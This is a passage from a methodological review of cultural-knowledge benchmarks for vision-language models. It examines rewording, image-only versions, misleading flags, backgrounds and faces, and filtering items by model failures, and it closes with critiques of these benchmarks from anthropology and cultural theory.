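The 12 models averaged 53.97% on the original questions, 52.03% on the reworded ones and 69.82% on the image questions. Tan and colleagues conclude that the models' cultural knowledge is fragile under rewording. But the reworded question asks for something different, and its options are countries instead of snacks, so it may simply be easier or harder. Three of the 12 models did better on the reworded questions.

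The image version was easier on average, probably because the pictures contained more information than the words. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated all 4,916 pictures from prompts that named both the object and the country. A prompt for jelly in West Java could produce a picture of a West Javanese kitchen or schoolchildren in local dress, while the reworded question gives only the word "jelly".

One of the published examples fits this explanation. Qwen2.5-VL-32B chose North Korea when asked in words where chess is the most popular sport played without a ball, but correctly chose Greece when given a picture instead. Chess looks the same everywhere, so something else in the picture probably pointed to Greece, or the model made a lucky guess, though Tan and colleagues take the example as evidence that visual information helps.

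The team also compared the generated pictures with real photographs for 100 of the facts. Three models averaged 74.67% on the generated pictures and 76.33% on the real ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. This comparison doesn't rule out country cues, since a real photograph of a snack in West Java can include the same kinds of background. Generating each picture again without naming the country would show how much the cues contribute.

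### How consistent are the answers?

On average, models answered both the reworded and the image version of a question correctly 42.19% of the time. Tan and colleagues treat this as a sign that models integrate text and images poorly. However, a model's score on both versions together can't exceed its score on the harder one. GPT-4o answered 63.36% of the reworded questions correctly, and 60.83% of questions correctly in both versions. When it got the reworded version right, it almost always got the image version right too. When it got only one version right, it was nearly always the image version.

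Tan and colleagues also report that models' answers to the two versions matched 62.53% of the time, but they count any two wrong answers as a match, even if the answers were different. Their detailed results show that models gave the same answer to both versions only about 47% of the time.

Those results also weaken the team's claim that models have an entrenched bias against less documented regions. The team points to how often models gave the same wrong answer in both versions, which was 8.13% of questions about North Korea and 2.00% of questions about the United States. But models made far more mistakes on the North Korean questions overall. When they got both versions wrong, they repeated their wrong answer 24% of the time for North Korea and 25% for the United States. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time.

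The regional scores themselves differ widely. The table shows averages across the 12 models.

| Region | Original | Reworded | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.92% | 77.42% | 80.87% |
| China | 61.87% | 67.76% | 82.20% |
| Ethiopia | 43.79% | 37.45% | 64.67% |
| Algeria | 50.74% | 36.75% | 53.34% |
| North Korea | 49.46% | 35.48% | 55.46% |

When the answer is a country, the gap between the United States and North Korea grows from 15 points to 42. Tan and colleagues suggest that uncertain models default to well-documented regions. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure would score higher on American questions than on North Korean ones, even if it knew both countries equally well. Counting how often each model chose each country would show how much of the gap comes from this defaulting.

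### Recognising a place and knowing where it is

Some benchmarks have separate sets of questions for recognition and knowledge. *Tanawpamana* (De Leon, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) does this for 499 heritage sites from the Philippines' official national registry. In the 1,960 recognition questions, a model matches a picture to a site's name or a name to a picture. The 2,086 knowledge questions cover history, location and legal status, and most have no image.

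All seven models scored between 90.0% and 99.2% on recognition when the wrong options were different kinds of site, such as a bridge and a fort for a picture of a church. When all the options were churches, they scored between 58.5% and 92.9%, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash scored above 70%. A test with only the easier options would have overstated the models' knowledge of Philippine heritage, because they could answer most questions by telling one kind of site from another.

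The location questions allow a direct comparison between words and pictures. The model has to place a site in Metro Manila, the rest of Luzon, the Visayas or Mindanao. In one version it gets the site's name, and in the other only a picture. Every model did worse with the picture. Gemini fell from 91.2% to 83.6%, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost 24 points. When De Leon and colleagues examined Gemini's reasoning, they found that it usually mistook the site for another and gave that other site's location, which suggests that it failed to recognize the site in the picture.

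The size of the loss is less certain, because names can reveal locations. Anyone who knows that Cebu is in the Visayas can place the Cebu Provincial Capitol without having heard of the building. If many names contain a town or province, the text version overstates how much the models know about the sites. De Leon and colleagues could check this by comparing the loss for sites with and without a place in the name.

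The dataset also has only one picture per site, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. A model may recognise that photograph but fail on another of the same site, or it may fail because the photograph was taken from an unusual angle. Using several pictures of each site would help test whether a model can recognise the site itself or only a specific photograph of it.

Nikandrou and colleagues found a wider gap between the word and picture versions of questions in CulturalBind, whose concepts are kinds of things rather than single sites. The table shows four of the 11 models. "Facts from words" refers to questions such as where people play the nadaswaram at weddings. The picture version replaces the instrument's name with "this wind instrument" and a photograph.

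| Model | Describes the concept from its name | Facts from words | Names the concept from a picture | Facts from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 56.2% | 32.4% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 77.4% | 47.1% | 36.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 52.2% | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 67.7% | 44.6% | 40.2% |

The larger Qwen model could describe many more concepts than the smaller one but recognised hardly any more of them. A bigger language model evidently adds much more knowledge of these concepts than ability to connect pictures with their names.

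Nikandrou and colleagues go further and call the two abilities "largely decoupled", because the correlation between describing a concept and recognising it is weak, even for the strongest models. The correlation is low for strong models partly because there are few concepts they can't describe, and when one group is so small, even a large gap in recognition produces a low correlation. GPT-5.2 could describe nine concepts in ten. It recognised 41.0% of those and 18.8% of the rest, a gap of 22 points. Qwen3-VL 8B had nearly the same gap, 21 points, but a higher correlation (0.286 against 0.177). Models do seem more likely to recognise a concept if they can describe it, although being able to describe it is far from enough.

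### Supplying the missing knowledge

If a model fails because it lacks information about an object, giving it that information should help. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,060 yes/no questions about whether a named object is in a picture. When the answer is no, the question names a similar object, such as a tambourine for a picture of a thavil, a South Indian drum. Models answered with no help, with a Wikipedia summary of the named object, with an example picture and its caption, or with the summary and the picture together.

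Most of the open models did no better with help, and many did worse. Of the seven that could take several images, only two improved with both the summary and the picture. With the summary alone, every model answered "yes" more often, which produced more false alarms. On an easier version, where the named object was quite different from the one pictured, such as a drink for a picture of an animal, the summary helped most models or did little harm. The models could apparently use the summary only for broad distinctions.

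People did benefit from the help, so it contained useful information. The researchers recruited participants who mostly didn't know the objects and gave each group a different kind of help. On F1, a 100-point measure that balances false alarms against misses, the groups scored 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both. But these results are from 2024, and the open models had at most 11 billion parameters. Many models of that period handled long prompts and several images badly, so the open models' failure to use a description doesn't show that they already knew what it said.

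The CulturalBind study used a more permanent method, knowledge editing, which usually changes a small part of a model to correct one mistake. The researchers found pictures that a model had misnamed and taught it the right name for one of them. They then tested whether it could name a different picture of the same concept, and whether it could answer factual questions about the concept from the picture alone. For example, a model might have read that South Indians play the nadaswaram at weddings. Once it has learned to call the instrument in the picture a nadaswaram, it should be able to use that fact.

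Models that had been taught to name pictures mostly couldn't answer the factual questions. After researchers retrained the last layer of Gemma 3 12B, it named every picture it had been taught and 62.4% of the others, but answered only 17.4% of the factual questions correctly. Across all the methods and models, 7% to 28% of the answers to these questions were correct. In a sample of Gemma's answers, 370 stayed the same after editing, 40 changed from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong.

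Gemma 3 12B answered only 43.1% of the factual questions correctly when it was given the concept's name in text, and its accuracy may be even lower for the concepts it couldn't recognise. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the gap between these scores and 100%. The rest could come from where the edit is made. Most of the methods change the model's later layers, and the name may become available only after the layers that recall facts have run. Editing the component that connects the image to the language model should avoid this delay, but it improved the factual scores by only two to five points.

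A model's score can therefore improve on naming questions without improving on questions about meaning or use. On a benchmark made up mostly of naming questions, the edit would look like a large improvement in cultural knowledge.

### When the image only identifies the country

An item that passes a text-only test needs its image, but the model may need very little of it. For example, a photograph might show a family meal in a Warsaw flat with a Polish calendar on the wall, with the question "What would the guests here probably bring?" Without the picture, the model can't know which country is meant. With it, the model could identify the country from the calendar and answer "flowers", although a guest in the doorway is clearly holding a cake. The item passes the text-only test whether the answer key has "flowers" or "cake", and if it has "flowers", the model gets the mark for a generalisation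 about Poles.

Mousi and colleagues had annotators judge whether each statement needed the image, but a person can correctly answer "yes" for the family meal too. Replacing the image with the country's name is a more informative test.

Nayak and colleagues found that a language model did better on CulturalVQA when given the country's name, but still scored well below GPT-4 with the image. Adding the names of objects that Google Lens had found helped more, but the model still scored lower than GPT-4. Many of the questions therefore require more information from the image than the country or a rough list of its contents. These scores are averages, so individual questions may need only the country. Publishing the results for each question would identify them.

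In another kind of task, the name of the country was enough without the picture. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the values models attribute to people in pictures, then replaced each picture with a short description, such as a person in a Christian church. Pictures improved the results most when the cue was religion or wealth. When the cue was nationality, the country's name had the most influence, and on one questionnaire about moral values, the picture either made no difference to three of the four models or worsened their results. Guessing people's values is very different from identifying a dish, and a photograph may contain little evidence of those values. But many cultural benchmarks also ask about customs that a picture doesn't show, and for those questions a model could easily rely on the country alone.

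### The cost of filtering by models' failures

Builders often run these tests before publishing a benchmark and remove or rewrite items that models can answer without the image. This catches many bad questions, but it also makes the benchmark depend on the models used for filtering.

PoVisLE filtered its items with 11 of the models it later evaluated, changing questions that these models could answer without the image. The low scores without the image are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. In the extreme case, if a benchmark removes every item that a model answers correctly without the image, that model will score 0% when run again with the same settings, even if some of its correct answers were lucky guesses and another model could answer many of the remaining items. Testing with models that took no part in the filtering would give a fairer result.

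Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. For CulturalBind, Nikandrou and colleagues replaced the object's name in factual questions with a phrase such as "this wind instrument", then removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could still answer from the wording alone. GPT-5.2 then scored 27.5 points lower on questions with pictures than on questions in words, the largest drop of any model. Some of that drop may be real, but the filter had removed the questions that GPT-5.2 could have answered without recognising the object. Any questions that only other models could answer this way stayed in the test.

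Removing items that models answer correctly also raises the share of items with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft items have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers 60% of the other 950. If the builders keep only the items where the model's answer doesn't match the key, 380 sound items remain, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of faulty items rises from 5% to almost 12%. The remaining items would also cover less of what is widely known about a culture, so a score on them wouldn't estimate how much of that culture a model knows.

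A benchmark outside the cultural field shows that difficulty and errors can rise together. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each of 540 images. For the hardest set, the model was given only the image, not the original question. Six open models scored between 1% and 9% without the images, so the questions easily passed the text-only test. But human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers in the hardest set, compared with 11.7% to 21.9% in the other three. Reviewers can catch such mistakes fairly reliably in charts and street scenes, but they would need to know the place to catch them in questions about a regional garment or a village festival.

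Benchmark builders can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping sound items that models answer without the image and labeling them. Researchers could then report one score for all items and another for those that need the image, and update the labels as models improve.

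## Tests that put misleading cues in the image or the question

Researchers can test whether a model is using an object or its surroundings by leaving the object in the picture and adding a cue that points to the wrong country. A text-only test can't show this because it removes both. For example, a picture of Philippine adobo can be shown with and without a Brazilian flag beside the dish. If the model answers "Philippines" without the flag and "Brazil" with it, the flag changed its answer. If it answers "Philippines" both times, the answer probably came from the food.

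### Flags and landmarks beside the object

Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this kind, ConfusedTourist, in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, which later appeared in the 2026 Findings of CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The test covers 243 items (181 dishes, 38 garments and 24 musical instruments). The paper reports 57 countries, though its appendix lists 53. Models have to name each item and its country of origin.

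To choose the misleading country, the researchers paired each thing with another from the same category. One method compares written descriptions. A program turns each description into a list of numbers, **v**, and calculates how similar two descriptions are:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ) / (‖**v**ᵢ‖ ‖**v**ⱼ‖)

The hard version of a picture uses the country of the item most similar to the one shown, and the easy version uses the country of the least similar item. Lemper, an Indonesian rice snack in a leaf wrapper, has a description similar to sushi's, so its hard version might include a Japanese flag. The formula printed in the paper picks the least similar item for the hard version, but the paper's text and examples describe the opposite. The other method uses the nearest country for the hard version and the farthest for the easy one.

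The researchers then added the misleading country's flag, a landmark from it, or both. In half of the altered pictures, they pasted these into the corners, each at most a fifth of the picture's width and height. For the other half, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to redraw the scene as if the object were in the misleading country.

Irawan and colleagues tested 11 models in 14 settings, four of which were GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning and answer length. Pasted cues lowered accuracy by an average of 8.43 percentage points, and generated scenes lowered it by 17.34. Flags lowered accuracy much more than landmarks, with reported drops of up to 18.4 points for pasted flags and 6.9 for pasted landmarks. These figures must be averages over models, because some individual models lost far more.

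The table shows how often answers named the right country in seven of the settings, using pasted flags and the distance method. The last two columns give the share of wrong answers that named the flag's country.

| Model | No added cue | Distant flag | Nearby flag | Errors naming the distant country | Errors naming the nearby country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 66.7% | 64.5% | 49.8% | 33.3% | 75.5% |
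| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 63.4% | 51.7% | 35.1% | 57.8% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4% | 63.5% | 34.1% | 57.0% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 52.3% | 34.6% | 19.4% | 85.5% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.9% | 10.4% | 8.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 25.5% | 11.4% | 7.6% | 47.6% | 63.1% |

The shares for nearby countries probably overstate the flag's effect, because a model that doesn't recognise a dish often guesses a neighbouring country anyway. The paper doesn't report how often models named the neighbour without a cue. With a pasted landmark from the nearest country, for example, GPT-5 at high reasoning lost less than four points, yet 37.2% of its errors named that country. Errors that name a distant country are better evidence, because models would seldom make them by chance.

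The researchers conclude that reasoning gave no significant protection, but their GPT-5 results suggest otherwise. A nearby flag lowered its score by 17 points at high reasoning and 28 at minimal reasoning. Each condition has about 211 pictures, so each score has a margin of error of nearly seven points, but the difference is still too large to be due to chance.

The larger drop for generated scenes is harder to interpret, because Gemini may have changed the object while redrawing the scene. Generated landmarks from distant countries lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 66.7% to 53.1% at high reasoning. GPT-5 named the landmark's country in only 16.2% of its errors, or less than 8% of all its answers. Errors in which it named other countries must have risen by about six percentage points, and the landmark doesn't explain those. The researchers rated 130 generated pictures at 4.49 out of 5, but their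 scale measures how natural the added element looks, not whether a dish or garment has kept its details. Garments, which went through an extra editing step to remove the people wearing them, scored lowest. Redrawing each object in a neutral scene would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

### A reasonable hint or a distraction?

Food photos rarely have a small flag in the corner. When they do, as on menus and recipe websites, the flag usually shows which country the dish comes from. Someone who had never seen adobo could sensibly answer "Brazil" too, going by the flag, and Irawan and colleagues don't compare the models with people.

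Whether a cue should change an answer depends on how clearly the object points to a country. Suppose a model is choosing between the Philippines and Brazil, and the flag's presence doesn't otherwise depend on how the dish looks. Then

odds given dish and flag = odds given dish × P(flag | Philippine dish) / P(flag | Brazilian dish)

Suppose also that Brazilian flags appear 20 times as often beside Brazilian dishes as beside Philippine ones. If the dish alone makes the Philippines 100 times as likely as Brazil, the flag reduces the odds to 5 to 1, and the model should still answer the Philippines. If the dish alone favours the Philippines by only 2 to 1, the flag shifts the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of Brazil. Answering Brazil is then reasonable, even though ConfusedTourist marks it wrong. A model relies too much on a cue when it gives the cue more weight than these odds justify and so misidentifies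 an object it could otherwise identify.

The models differ greatly by this standard. With a distant flag, about 12% of GPT-5's answers at high reasoning named the flag's country, but its error rate rose by only about two points, so it would probably have got most of those questions wrong anyway. Qwen3-VL-8B named the flag's country in 84% of its answers and lost about three-quarters of its correct ones, so it seems mainly to have been identifying flags. Models also followed the cue more often in regions where their accuracy was lower (a correlation of −0.76), as one would expect if they use cues more when they are less able to answer without them.

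The researchers tried telling models to identify the object itself and ignore surrounding cues. This often helped, but in one case it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They give examples rather than overall scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

*World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used more natural cues in its benchmark, CultureMix. It showed 247 dishes from 30 countries on a plain white background, beside another dish, in front of a street or landmark, or with both a second dish and a background. An image generator produced the 23,000 pictures, and people checked them. Across ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, backgrounds lowered accuracy in identifying the dish's country by 14 points, while a second dish lowered it by about 1. Ordinary streets lowered accuracy about as much as landmarks did, so the problem isn't limited to cues that look like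 labels, such as flags.

On average, 15% of the models' answers changed to the country of the added cue, and another 12% changed to a different country on the same continent. Editing errors alone wouldn't push answers towards the country shown in the background, though they could make models less accurate. The white background is also a cleaner baseline than ConfusedTourist's original photographs, which may already contain helpful cues.

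### The same dish with a different person

People in a photograph can also be cues. *When Tom Eats Kimchi* (Kim, Thu and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs of food, clothes and festivals from Azerbaijan, Myanmar, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. An image generator replaced the people's faces to make them look African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian, while the food or clothing was meant to stay the same. The benchmark, MixCuBe, has 33 original photographs for each category in each country, and four altered versions of each photograph.

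The three models tested, all from 2024, were 7.64 points less accurate on average at naming the country when the faces had changed. The drop was only 2.04 points when the new faces resembled the country's population. The table gives some of GPT-4o's results.

| Subject | Original | East Asian | Caucasian | South Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, clothes | 82% | 79% | 64% | 58% | 55% |
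| Myanmar, food | 76% | 76% | 58% | 48% | 58% |
| South Korea, clothes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| United Kingdom, clothes | 91% | 94% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

The Myanmar results are the most informative because they suggest that editing damage did not cause the drop. All four altered versions went through the same editing, but the East Asian ones scored about the same as the originals. GPT-4o seems to have used the faces to identify clothes and food. The exact differences are uncertain because each photograph is worth three points. GLM-4v-Plus, another of the three models, showed no such pattern for Myanmar's clothes.

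The largest drop, for photographs of Azerbaijani clothes, is weaker evidence. GPT-4o identified 79% of the originals but only 21% of the versions edited to show South Asian faces. It did almost as badly with every other replacement, including Caucasian faces. The editing may have damaged these pictures, or GPT-4o may have been trained on the originals. Kim, Thu and colleagues raise both possibilities for their results in general. Replacing each face with another of the same apparent ethnicity would test both.

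Faces hardly affected GPT-4o's results for South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It could presumably recognise a hanbok, the traditional Korean dress, whoever was wearing it. As with GPT-5 and flags, the cue matters most for the objects the model recognises least well. InternVL2.5-26B, the third model, doesn't fit this pattern. With South Asian faces, its score fell from 100% to 73% on Korean food and from 88% to 58% on British festivals.

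### False locations in the question

The wording of a question can mislead a model in the same way. Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024), in *WorldCuisines*, asked models to name dishes in 30 languages and dialects. Each question gave no location, a correct one or a misleading one. For a picture of eggs Benedict, a misleading question mentions lunch at a Korean restaurant the day before, then asks what the dish in the picture is called.

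GPT-4o answered 88.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with no location, 91.6% with a correct location and 82.3% with a misleading one. When it had to write the name itself, the scores were 21.9%, 37.5% and 14.8%. Some other models of the time, such as Llama 3.2 90B, lost more on the multiple-choice questions. Llama's score fell from 77.7% to 64.0%. Each of the three kinds of question seems to use a separate sample of about 500 pictures, so differences of a few points could come from the pictures.

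The misleading question includes a remark about a Korean lunch yesterday, which doesn't identify the dish in the image as Korean. People usually mention things because they are relevant, so a listener might take the remark as a hint. But a model that answers "bibimbap" has followed the remark and ignored the image, which shows a poached egg on a muffin.

Newer models do better on WorldCuisines as a whole. Irawan and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 92.7% on naming dishes and 78.4% on choosing their country, both in multiple-choice form. GPT-4o scored 66.5% on choosing the country. Irawan and colleagues don't give a separate score for questions with false locations, so GPT-5's higher overall score doesn't show whether false locations still mislead it.

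### Accepting a false statement after a true one

In M2CQA, a benchmark of true and false statements by Mousi and colleagues, the misleading cue is the statement itself. One picture shows a lantern in a street with Ramadan decorations. The model judges separate statements that the lantern most likely represents Ramadan, Christmas Eve or Diwali. If it accepts both the Ramadan and Christmas Eve statements, it may have recognised only that the lantern is festive.

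The main measure is the share of accepted true statements for which the model also accepts at least one of the two false ones. If *T* is the share of true statements that a model accepts and *A* is the share of items on which it judges all three statements correctly, the measure is

(*T* − *A*) / *T*

Gemma 3 27B accepted 93% of the true statements in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), and its rate on this measure was 30%, so it judged all three statements correctly for only about 65% of the pictures. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate was 10% in English, 14% in MSA and 17% in dialect.

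Mousi and colleagues argue that this measure detects failures that ordinary accuracy misses. It does correct the impression given by the 93%, but most of the difference arises because the model has two chances to accept a false statement. Gemma correctly rejected 81% of the false statements in MSA. If its mistakes were independent, it would accept at least one of two false statements 34% of the time, slightly more than the 30% observed. Accepting the true statement didn't make Gemma more likely to accept a false one.

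A model can also get a low rate by rejecting nearly every statement, true or false. Fanar-Oryx, a model built for Arabic, had a rate of only 15% in dialect, but it also rejected 29% of the true statements. Readers need both numbers to judge whether a model recognized the false statements or was just inclined to reject statements.

Some models' rates changed a lot depending on whether they answered or reasoned first. Fanar-Oryx's rate in dialect was 11% when it answered first and 39% when it reasoned first. An example with Qwen3-VL-32B suggests why. The model was given the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and is visible in the picture. It accepted the statement when it answered first, but when it reasoned first, it noted the star anise in the picture and still rejected the statement because it considered the spice more typical of South and East Asia. The researchers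 count this as background knowledge overriding the image, though the statement does make a claim about Middle Eastern cooking that a model has to assess. Gemma's rates were lower when it reasoned first, so neither order gave lower rates for every model.

Some of the false statements may be partly true. For example, men do wear the khanjar dagger on ceremonial occasions, so accepting that it is a ceremonial sword is a smaller mistake than calling a Ramadan lantern a Christmas decoration. When annotators checked 15% of the benchmark, two people agreed about 78% of the time on whether the picture supported a statement.

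### Several cultures in one comic

*Culture in a Frame* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses comics because a drawn scene can contain things from many places. Its benchmark, C3B, published at ICLR 2026, has 1,023 generated comic images for its recognition and conflict tasks, which average 2.28 cultures per image. Models must choose the cultures in the background, choose the list of culturally typical objects that matches the picture, and detect whether any object conflicts with the background and, if so, which one.

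On the question about background cultures, people scored 92% for pictures with one culture and 69% for pictures with four or five, while the average for 11 open models fell from 48% to 26%. Pictures with more cultures also have more correct options to select, so mixed cues may not explain all of the extra difficulty.

When asked whether there was any conflict, people scored 100% at every level and the models scored about 50%. The pictures came from prompts that asked for cultural conflicts, so always answering "yes" might score very well. Some models also failed for reasons unrelated to culture. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept answering "A" to one question, and LLaVA-NeXT often described the picture instead of answering. Most of the 11 models were old when the paper appeared, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

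### Ordinary items, where the cues agree

Most cultural benchmarks use photographs, such as one of a Korean family eating kimchi at home, in which everything points to the same country. A model can get the answer from the object, the setting or a generalisation about the people, and its score doesn't show which it used.

The experiments show that models sometimes rely on settings and generalisations. Changing the background changed many answers about food, and changing the faces changed some of GPT-4o's answers. An answer that changed with the face was stereotype-consistent in the sense used here, because it followed from an assumption about who wears or eats what. Models probably relied on similar assumptions for some of their correct answers to the original photographs.

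WorldCuisines gives a rough idea of how much a cue can help when it matches the picture. GPT-4o wrote the correct name of a dish 37.5% of the time when the question gave a correct location and 21.9% when it gave none. If the two samples of pictures were equally hard, about two in five of its correct answers with a location depended on having it. The location is useful context that doesn't give away the answer, since a model that has never learned the name "coxinha" can't get it from knowing that the dish is from Brazil. But a benchmark that always gives the location tests whether a model can name a dish once it knows the country, which is easier than recognising the dish without that help.

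Questions that ask only for the country are more exposed to this problem, because there the cue supplies the whole answer.

### From these tests to real use

Misleading cues may lower a model's accuracy much less in everyday use than on a test designed around them. In most real photographs, the surroundings are probably a good guide to what people are eating or wearing, and a model that ignored them would do worse. If 5% of users' photographs contained misleading cues, and these lowered accuracy on those photographs by 17 points, overall accuracy would fall by less than one point.

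That loss would affect migrants cooking at home, restaurants abroad and families with mixed backgrounds far more than other people. Kim, Park and colleagues argue that mixed scenes are common, citing a ramen shop near the Eiffel Tower, but none of these studies measures how often such scenes appear in the pictures people send to chatbots. Users can also add information or question an answer, while the tests allow only one reply. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may be less influenced by these cues.

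### Items that separate an object from its setting

Benchmark builders can use these experiments to write better items. The table applies four designs to the agal.

| Design | Example | What a correct answer makes less likely | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting cues | A man in a tailed Qatari cord stands in front of Kuwait's water towers | The model used the background | Show the same cord in Doha and on a plain background too |
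| Atypical examples | A man in Doha wears a baseball cap, and the question asks what is on his head | The model used a generalisation about Qataris | Take the answer from the picture, not from the country label |
| Near neighbours | Qatari and Saudi cords appear on identical backgrounds | The model recognised only "Gulf dress" | Check that people from both countries can tell them apart |
| Paired statements | "The cord has two long tails" and "The cord has no tails" accompany the same picture | The model accepts anything plausible | Give credit only if both judgements are correct |

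To test conflicting cues, benchmark builders need pictures that differ only in the setting. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* uses a collection of such pictures called Cultural Counterfactuals. It has about 59,800 images in 10,300 sets, each showing the same person in different religious, national or economic settings. Builders could make similar sets with a garment or dish in place of the person. They would also need to check that the editing works equally well for every country's objects, because errors caused by poor edits could be mistaken for a model's lack of cultural knowledge.

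The choice of distractors also matters, because a Kuwaiti background can't lead a model to answer "Kuwait" if Kuwait isn't among the options. With atypical examples, it is hard to find an answer that the picture supports. Pearl-X's question about the spiciness of kabsa couldn't have an atypical version, because its answer isn't visible in the pictures.

Builders should also report how individual answers change. Suppose a model identifies 70 of 100 cords on a plain background and 60 with a misleading one. It may have lost ten correct answers, or lost 25 and gained 15 by luck. Counting the correct answers that changed to the misleading country would measure overreliance much more directly than the ten-point drop. Including pictures with a correct cue would show how much the model gains from context, which a test with only misleading cues can't measure.

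## Criticism from anthropology and cultural theory, and the builders' replies

Changing a background can show that a model relied on the wrong part of a picture, but not whether the concept list describes a culture well. Most critics who raise that question read benchmarks as texts rather than running models. They compare the builders' idea of culture with what anthropologists, linguists and scholars of images have written about it.

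### How the critics worked

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) reviews 57 papers from 2022 to 2024 on culture and language technology, recording which proxies for culture they used and which limitations they acknowledged. Of these papers, 36% used nationality as a proxy. They acknowledged three main limitations: 40% covered only a few cultures, 28% used categories too coarse to capture variation within a group, and 12% had static data. These percentages include only papers that acknowledged the limitation. Since nearly all benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, the share with static data must be far higher than 12%.

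AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, chose 20 benchmarks by hand and read them closely. They distinguish four ways of treating culture: as knowledge (foods, holidays), as preference (values measured by surveys), as dynamics (what people do and say in particular situations) and as bias (stereotypes and the harm they cause). Most of the benchmarks, they argue, treat culture as knowledge or preference. They also describe six recurring problems:

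- data from websites whose users are mostly Western and urban
- countries treated as cultures
- a few annotators treated as representatives of a whole group
- moral questions reduced to survey scales
- an assumption that members of a culture agree
- questions without social or historical context

Their table of these problems has 21 rows, although they give the number of benchmarks as 20. They mark six benchmarks for treating countries as cultures and 16 for relying on a few annotators. The table is sometimes inconsistent with the text. For example, they criticise BBQ, a test of social bias, for lacking context in the text, but don't mark it for that in the table. The sample was also hand-picked, so the categories are more useful than the counts.

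Both reviews are about language models, so applying their findings to questions about pictures requires a separate argument. AlKhamissi and colleagues exclude image benchmarks because they think pictures need a different framework, although their table includes M5, which has image tasks.

Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) examined 35 papers in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn from Cultural Theory*. They also took one CVQA picture, of a rice cake from the Philippines, and checked CVQA's questions about it against seven kinds that scholars of visual culture might ask. CVQA's questions covered two of the seven, the cake's name and when people sell it. They didn't cover its appearance, how people eat it with the other things on the plate, its religious meaning, who makes or eats it, or whether it is usually homemade.

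The comparison is a little unfair to CVQA, which allowed at most three questions per picture. Some of the suggested questions are also flawed. Saying what colour the cake is requires no cultural knowledge, and asking which age group or gender typically eats it invites a generalisation that the picture can't confirm. But the example shows how easily a benchmark's questions about an object can miss most of what it means to people.

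### Countries are not cultures

National borders result from wars, treaties and colonial rule, and people on both sides of a border often share a language, a religion and a cuisine. AlKhamissi and colleagues give two examples of labels that are too broad. SeaExam groups Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, and LLM-GLOBE uses Arabic to represent "Middle Eastern culture".

This criticism applies more strongly to image benchmarks than to text ones. In a text question, the country is usually background information, as in "What do people in Iraq eat at weddings?", and a country label that is too broad makes the answer incomplete. In an image question, the country is often the answer, so if families on both sides of the Saudi-Kuwaiti border wear the same head cord, a key that accepts only "Kuwait" is wrong. Pearl-X partly addresses this by including concepts that belong to several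 countries, but many of its questions still assume that each country has one version of a concept.

Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026), in *NORMVIZ*, defend the use of countries, arguing that people in a country share some history and experience and that countries are a practical starting point for sorting data by place. School systems, public holidays and currencies are national. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly agree, since they would keep the nation as one layer alongside local, religious and diaspora communities.

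### A fixed list and a changing culture

At its simplest, this criticism is that a fixed answer key becomes outdated as customs change. Builders can reduce the problem by dating each answer. Photographs make this easier because they often have dates, while a sentence such as "Qataris wear a tailed cord" usually doesn't.

Zhou and colleagues base a deeper argument on a theory of how signs come to stand for social groups. In the American Midwest, many people call a fizzy drink "pop", so the word can indicate where a speaker comes from. Once people notice this, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes cultural knowledge in its own right, and it can persist after people drop the habit. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that come from the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

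A dataset collected from what people write about a group therefore contains the writers' beliefs about that group. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such datasets can contain only stereotypes, and that they leave out whatever nobody thinks worth mentioning. This conclusion is less harsh than it sounds, because Zhou and colleagues use "stereotype" for any association that people talk about, including true ones. They also say these datasets can still be useful.

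The argument applies to only some parts of an image benchmark. CultureVerse's concept list fits the description well because it came from Wikipedia documents. MaRVL's speakers named things they considered common or representative, which is also a statement about their culture. A photograph is different because it is evidence that somebody wore the cord or cooked the dish, whatever people say about it. But someone chose the photograph because it looked typical, and its caption and question are again statements about a group.

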